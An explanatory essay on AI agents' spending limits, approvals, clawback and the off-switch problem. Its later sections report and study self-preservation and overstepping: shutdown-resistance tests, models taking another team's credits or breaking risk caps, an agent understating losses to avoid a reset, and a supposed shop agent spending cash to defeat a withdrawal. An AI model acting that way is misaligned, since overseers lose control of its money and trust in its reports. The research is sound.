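OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, work continuously across the apps their users connect. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what the agent does on its own and can pause it at any time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) adds that users can write their own rules and that a separate check runs before a dot acts.

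Purchases are controlled more strictly, as every one requires a security check, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number for the purchase only after this approval. Neither the agent nor the seller sees the real number, whereas an agent with a Mercury card can fetch the number and use it without asking. OpenAI first offered the wallet to US subscribers on its Pro plan in November and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

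Businesses can loosen the equivalent control. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* explains that, by default, a person must approve actions that change something in a connected app, but that whoever builds the agent can configure this. An employee annoyed by the approval requests may therefore be able to switch off a safeguard the company relies on.

A bank can enforce a spending limit even when the customer has no control over the agent. In November 2026, TrueLayer, a company that arranges payments directly from bank accounts, announced a pilot with the pizza chain Papa Johns and several UK banks. The customer sets a limit for a seller or a period, and the bank declines any payment above it. The customer can cancel the permission at any time in the bank's app. In the pilot, Papa Johns' own agent took the order and paid for it. Because Papa Johns profits when customers buy more pizza,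 a limit held by the company would have been much less reassuring than one held by the bank.

At FluxA, a monthly limit of 0 disables the cap, so a user who typed 0 to stop an agent from spending would instead let it spend without limit.

### What tight limits cost

The main objection to tight limits is that they block good purchases along with bad ones. *APEX* (2026) tested spending rules for agents that pay for access to online services. The rules cut total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded, because the software blocked those that exceeded the budget. *APEX* treats the blocked requests as evidence that the rules worked, but if those purchases would have brought in more than $150, the limits cost the principal more than they saved.

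A limit can also waste the money already spent. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) notes that simple usage limits often cut off work before it is finished. If a research task costs $60 and the agent must stop at $50, the principal may have paid $50 for nothing. Removing the limit is risky too. The same paper mentions a student who accidentally used up an entire course's budget. Software that estimated a task's cost before starting and asked for the extra $10 would avoid both outcomes.

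Approvals cost time. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) describes an agent's autonomy as a "budgeted privilege" that uses up human attention as well as money and tolerance for risk. It recommends choosing the plan that gives the highest

expected value − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failure − ν × human attention

The organisation sets the weights λ, μ and ν according to how much it cares about each item. The same reasoning can suggest where to put an approval threshold. A review is worth its cost when the payment is larger than

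cost of a review ÷ (share of payments that are mistakes × share of mistakes the reviewer catches)

Suppose a review takes three minutes of a $40-an-hour employee's time, so it costs $2. If 2% of payments are mistakes that waste the whole sum, and the reviewer catches every one, the threshold for review should be $100. Reviewing a $25 payment would cost $2 and save only 50 cents on average. If a tired reviewer catches only half of the mistakes, the threshold rises to $200.

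Approval fatigue makes this worse, because more requests leave the reviewer less time for each one. A person with an hour a day can spend six minutes on each of ten requests, but only 30 seconds on each of 120. A low approval threshold may therefore let through more large mistakes than a high one, because the important requests arrive among dozens of trivial ones. Having another agent review the requests is cheaper but doesn't guarantee better judgement, as Project Vend's lenient AI manager showed.

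Waiting for approval can also mean missing a discount. If a supplier offers 20% off a $600 order until midnight and the only person who can approve it is asleep, the shop misses out on $120 in savings. Human managers face the same problem, but one reason to use an agent is that it can work all night.

### Widening limits after good conduct

The usual reply is to start with tight limits and relax them as the agent proves reliable, as companies do with new employees. OpenAI seems to plan something similar for its wallet. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reports that the company expects users eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods.

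A good record justifies raising an agent's spending limit only up to a point. Suppose an agent has made 300 payments of $50 without misusing any. If its true rate of misuse were 1%, it would have a record this clean only about 5% of the time, so the rate is probably lower. At a 1% rate, the expected loss on a $50 payment is 50 cents. If the principal raised the limit to $5,000 and the rate stayed the same, the expected loss on a payment of that size would be $50. The record also can't show whether the rate would stay the same. An agent may handle small, routine orders well but large, unfamiliar ones badly, and an agent that would divert money only when the sum was large enough would have the same record.

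The principal also needs to know what the record covers. A record of profits would not reveal that an agent had lied to suppliers, as agents did in the vending simulations. DX Terminal Pro kept a fuller log, linking each user's settings to the prompt, the model's reasoning, the checks and the final trade. If the principal changes the model behind an agent, the old record is much weaker evidence about the new model, even if the agent keeps its name.

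Widening spending limits by a fixed formula is risky. If a principal doubled a $500 float after every clean month, the float would reach $512,000 after ten clean months, more than the float in the earlier example reached in a year with no sweep. The extra money would come from the principal instead of from profits, but the agent would still direct it. Raising the float by 10% a month would bring it to only about $1,570 after a year.

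An agent's spending limit can rise even if the agent has no record of spending well. When an agent reaches its limit at FluxA, the user can approve that one payment or raise the limit and try again. A person who has approved five exceptions in a week may raise the limit to stop the interruptions. The agent can then spend more without approval because it asked often, even if it wasn't seeking a higher limit.

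Raising an agent's spending limit increases its exercised power. In the earlier example with four equally likely goals, raising the budget from $1,000 to $5,000 puts the last goal within reach and lifts the agent's score from 0.75 to 1. But a higher limit doesn't by itself increase retained power. If the principal can restore the old limit at once and the agent has put nothing beyond the principal's reach, the agent keeps none of the gain.

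But a higher limit makes it easier for an agent to gain power that it keeps. An agent with $5,000 can prepay for much more computing than one with $500, in a single payment that looks routine. The higher limit also becomes harder to reverse as the business grows to depend on it. A shop whose float has risen from $500 to $5,000 has more customers to supply and perhaps staff to pay. Returning to $500 would cut its purchases by 90% if its stock sold at the same rate.

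Temporary increases reduce this risk. *AESP* allows a short-term policy to run alongside a permanent one, so a shop could raise its agent's float to $2,000 for December and let the limit fall back to $500 in January. The agent would keep the larger float only if someone looked at the results and renewed the increase.

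## How much can a principal claw back, and would the agent resist?

*Clawback* is the principal's recovery of money or assets already handed over or spent. A principal that changes its mind about a budget may have to end the agent's authority to spend, recover unspent money, and undo the agent's purchases. Cancelling a card takes seconds and needs nobody else's agreement. Recovering unspent cash is nearly as easy if the money is in the principal's own account. Undoing a purchase depends on the seller, who may have already delivered the goods and not want them back.

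In company law, "clawback" usually refers to recovering executives' pay. Since 2023, US stock exchanges have required listed companies to recover bonuses from the previous three years that were too high because of accounting errors. If an executive received a $1 million bonus but would have earned $600,000 under the corrected accounts, the company must generally recover $400,000, even if the executive did nothing wrong. An unpaid AI agent has no bonus to return, so the threat of losing one can't deter it, and the principal has to recover its money from whoever has it now.

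### Orders that still bind the principal

Suppliers don't know that a principal has stopped its agent unless somebody tells them. Under agency law, a principal may have to honour an order from someone who only seemed to have permission, if the principal's own conduct gave that impression. This *apparent authority* can outlast the real permission. It ends when the supplier learns that the permission has ended or can no longer reasonably believe that it continues.

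These rules were developed for human agents, and courts have decided few cases about AI. But US law on electronic transactions lets software form a contract without a person reviewing it, so a company that lets a program order in its name will probably have to pay for what it orders.

Suppose an agent has ordered $200 of mugs from the same wholesaler every Monday for three months, with 30 days to pay. The principal cancels the agent's card on Friday but overlooks an order email the agent has scheduled for Monday. The wholesaler ships the mugs as usual and has a good claim to the $200. To prevent this, the principal should write to regular suppliers on the day it stops the agent and cancel any scheduled messages and recurring orders.

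A seller who delivered goods and accepted payment in good faith can usually keep the money, even if the agent broke its instructions by buying them. The principal has a better case if the seller knew the agent lacked permission, or if the agent paid the same bill twice.

### Reversing a payment

A *chargeback* reverses a card payment through the banks. The cardholder disputes the charge, and their bank can take the money back from the seller's bank unless the seller shows that the charge was valid. Card networks typically allow about four months for a dispute. Chargebacks work well when goods never arrive, arrive broken or differ from their description. They aren't available simply because the buyer regrets the purchase, so the Stockholm café could not have used one to recover the money for 3,000 rubber gloves that arrived as ordered.

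A fraud claim is unlikely to help either. US credit-card law treats a charge as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A principal that gave its agent the card will struggle to meet that test.

Cryptocurrency has no chargebacks, but Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar stablecoins, can freeze their tokens at an address. A freeze stops the tokens from moving but does not by itself return them to the principal. The issuers mostly act at the request of courts or police, which can take days, whereas an agent can exchange stablecoins in seconds for ether, which no company can freeze.

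On the Stellar and XRP Ledger networks, an issuer can set up a token with a clawback function, which lets the issuer later remove units from any holder's account. This works even if nobody can extract the wallet's key, because the issuer doesn't need the wallet's signature. But only the issuer can use the function, so a principal that uses another company's token has to persuade that company to act.

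A principal could issue its own token for its agents to spend, but suppliers would have little reason to accept it. Once an agent has paid a supplier, the principal would be clawing back the tokens from the supplier, who may already have delivered the goods. If the agent has exchanged the tokens for ether, the principal can take the tokens back from the buyer, but the ether stays in the agent's wallet.

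### How much of $1,000 comes back

Suppose a principal entrusts $1,000 to a shop agent and stops it a month later. The agent still has $250 in cash. It has spent $500 on stock that would resell for $300, paid a $100 refundable deposit and spent $150 on advertising and delivery. It has also placed $200 of binding orders that the principal has not yet paid for.

| Where the money went | Amount | What comes back |
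|---|---|---|
| Cash | $250 | $250 |
| Stock | $500 | $300 |
| Refundable deposit | $100 | $100 |
| Advertising and delivery | $150 | $0 |
| Total before outstanding orders | $1,000 | $650 |
| Binding orders still to pay for | | −$200 |
| Final recovery | | $450 |

The principal gets back $450, or 45% of its money, even though it ended the agent's authority completely. This assumes that the goods delivered under the binding orders are worthless to the principal. If it could resell them at 60% of cost, like the rest of the stock, it would recover another $120, for a total of $570.

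The money also comes back slowly. On the first day, the principal has only the $250 in cash, and paying for the outstanding orders would reduce that to $50 until it sold some stock or got the deposit back. If it needed money urgently, it might have to accept less than $300 for the stock.

The agent can't direct any of the missing $550, so none of it is retained capital. Advertisers and suppliers have most of it, and the rest is the difference between what the stock cost and what it would sell for. A low recovery rate is therefore evidence that the withdrawal was costly, not that the agent kept any of the money.

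Recovery can be negative. If the agent had placed $700 of binding orders for things the principal couldn't use, the principal would end up $50 worse off than if it had lost the $1,000. Frequent sweeps reduce the cash at risk but not the amount owed on orders.

### Andon Market's lease

Andon Market's largest known commitment is its lease, which runs for three years according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). At $7,500 a month, the rent comes to $270,000, far more than Luna's $100,000 budget. Andon Labs signed the lease and owes the rent, although Good Morning America described Luna as locked into it.

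By mid-September, the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Five months' rent would have been $37,500 of that $40,000 decline, leaving only $2,500 for wages and unsold stock, so Andon Labs probably pays some of the shop's costs separately.

If Andon Labs had taken back the whole $60,000 at that point, about 31 months and $232,500 of rent would have remained on the lease. The recovered money would have covered eight of those months. Andon Labs might not have owed the full amount, because a landlord in California generally can't collect rent that it could reasonably have replaced by finding a new tenant. If a new tenant had taken over the shop after six months at the same rent, Andon Labs would have owed about $45,000.

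Andon Labs could also keep the shop open without Luna, so the lease gives Luna no leverage over it, even though it makes closing the shop expensive. Felix, one of the clerks, said he was almost running the store already, while the AI worked through a checklist.

### Why an agent might resist

An agent scored only on its closing balance, as in Vending-Bench 2, does better if it avoids a withdrawal. It could resist without openly refusing. In the $1,000 example, suppose the agent hears that a withdrawal is coming and spends its $250 of cash on more stock. If that stock also resells for 60% of its cost, the principal gets $150 for it, and total recovery falls from $450 to $350. The agent could also place new orders or delay cancelling old ones. These moves look like ordinary trading, so a principal that expects resistance should cut off spending before announcing the withdrawal.

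An agent might instead treat the request as information about what the principal wants. The principal may need the money for wages, or may have noticed that the agent's new product line is a mistake. If the agent aims to serve the principal and knows it could be wrong about how, it has a reason to hand the money over.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this reasoning mathematically. A robot has a plan and moves first. It can carry out the plan at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is.

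The robot's incentive to wait is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

U is the plan's value to the human, and switching off has a value of 0. π(U) is the chance that the human lets the plan go ahead, given U, and E is an average over the robot's beliefs about U. The first term is the value the robot expects from waiting, and the second is the value it expects from the better of acting at once and switching itself off.

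Suppose a shop agent wants to spend $1,000 on stock for a holiday sale. It thinks there is a 70% chance that the purchase is worth $300 to the principal, and a 30% chance that it would cost the principal $400 because the principal needs the cash for something the agent doesn't know about. The agent can place the order now, which would stop the principal from withdrawing the money, or leave the principal free to withdraw it.

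Ordering now is worth 0.7 × $300 − 0.3 × $400 = $90 on average. If the agent waits and the principal always decides correctly, only a good purchase goes ahead, so waiting is worth 0.7 × $300 = $210. The agent's incentive to wait is the difference, $120. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a perfectly rational human never does worse by waiting, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

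The result weakens when the principal makes mistakes. If the principal is wrong a fraction q of the time, for good and bad purchases alike, waiting is worth $210 − $330 × q. That is still better than ordering now if q is below about 36%. But if the agent were 99% sure that the purchase was good, it would wait only if q were below about 1.3%, and if it were completely certain, it would override a principal who ever made a mistake.

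An agent is sometimes right to override a human's instruction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off. Similarly, a shop agent should refuse to hand over money to a customer who poses as the owner and asks for it back.

An agent that doubts everything becomes less useful, so making agents very uncertain is only a partial solution. In the model, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Extra caution reduces an agent's value more when the agent has more actions to choose from, as a shop manager does.

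### Objections to the game

Several papers show how easily the incentive to defer can disappear. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the agent has this incentive only if it has well-calibrated doubts about its goal and regards the human's decisions as reasonably good evidence about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human is the robot's only source of information in their model. An agent with other sources might read the company's accounts to see whether the principal really needs the money before deciding whether to return it.

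*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a robot that knows things the human doesn't, much as a shop agent may know that a withdrawal would make a payment to a supplier fail. In this game, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Letting the robot send a limited message never makes the expected outcome worse, but it can lead the robot to defer either more often or less often.

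Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether an agent would value learning about our preferences. Even if it did, it might not be certain that it would learn our real preferences.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) offers the most practical criticism, which concerns an AI system whose goal contains an error. In one example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the system treats a serious harm as a benefit. The error does damage in only half of those cases, but the human then loses 50 units in a game where they can gain at most 2. The faulty system ignores the shutdown instruction because it can't discover the mistake by learning within its mistaken goal. The expected loss is 5% × 50 = 2.5 units, which is more than the human could gain.

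Carey then adds a shutdown command that the system must obey whatever it calculates. The human can now expect to gain 0.9 units. The equivalent for a shop is a bank account that the principal can empty without the agent's cooperation. But when Carey gives the system the option of a route on which the human can't issue the command, the faulty version takes it. An agent could similarly move money out of the account before the principal tries to withdraw it.

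A principal could also reward the agent for complying, but the reward has to be exactly right. Carey shows that a large reward for shutting down leads even a sound system to shut down when it should be working. If the reward only matches what the system would have earned by continuing, a trivial benefit from avoiding the command is enough for the system to avoid it. A principal that credits its agent with the usual profit on any money the agent hands over has the same problem. The agent gains by keeping the cash if the credit is slightly too low, and by handing over money it should have spent on stock if the credit is too high.

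Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent their off switch from being pressed, or to cause it to be pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, questions whether such theorems justify fears of catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat what he finds on a walk than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer trading with $1,000 to having no money, but prefer to return it once the principal asks.

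### What tests have found

Current models usually stop when their operator tells them to. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models by inserting stop requests into records of software tasks. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator. In 63,000 trials across three sets of tasks, they failed to comply with 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of requests. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on one set. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine and carried on anyway, often to finish their work.

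Without the signature check, the models were much less reliable. Claude Fable 5's failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose to 47.5%. Some models also obeyed fake requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored genuine requests, but it stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones hidden in the data it was reading. A principal that expects to withdraw money should therefore give the agent a way to verify the request, because otherwise the agent may ignore a genuine request or obey a fake one.

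One request, which comes close to a budget withdrawal, told the model that it had used 95% of its token allowance and must stop immediately. Without the signature check, this message had the highest failure rate of the six Biyani and colleagues tried, at 20.6% on one set of tasks and 31.1% on another. Kimi K3 took it as a reason to hurry, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". A shop agent that reacted the same way might spend its remaining cash before the deadline. In the main trials, models resisted least when told that the task itself had been cancelled, so a principal may meet less resistance by cancelling the agent's task as well as its budget.

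Earlier results looked more alarming, but much of the apparent resistance may have been confusion about conflicting instructions. Thorstad reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three leading models avoided shutdown 88–95% of the time while solving mathematics problems. Telling the models to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Other researchers eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown.

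*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not a probability, and covers only models available up to mid-2025.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) involves budgets more directly. It tested ten models on office tasks that they could finish by breaking a rule. In one, an agent short of computing credits could take another team's without the finance department's approval. Overall, the models broke the rules in 5.1% of trials. The rate rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210 when no permitted route would work. GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortage and left the task unfinished. Telling the models that success was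 critical made no difference.

A profit target can be enough to make an agent break a limit. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Ling, Han and Wang (2026) tested eight models in financial and business roles. None exceeded a cap on risky investments when asked outright to do so, but two exceeded it more than 90% of the time when given only a target for returns. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026) describes a scripted case in which an agent managing an investment fund understated its losses to avoid a reset that would have erased its memory. Because the script made the reset a consequence of honest reporting, the case shows what a model can do under pressure but doesn't measure how often it would do so.

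No agent in these experiments was asked to return money it could have kept, and no published study appears to have tested this. Ling and colleagues looked for broken rules, deception, discrimination and misuse of private data, but not for refusal to return funds. Users of DX Terminal Pro could withdraw uninvested money, and their agents had no way to stop them.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by giving shop agents a float, asking for half of it back midway through, and recording how much each agent returned and how quickly. They could score some agents on their closing balance and others on total profit, including any money they returned. They would also need to count the cash each agent put into stock, deposits or new orders after the request, and compare it with the spending of similar agents that received no request.
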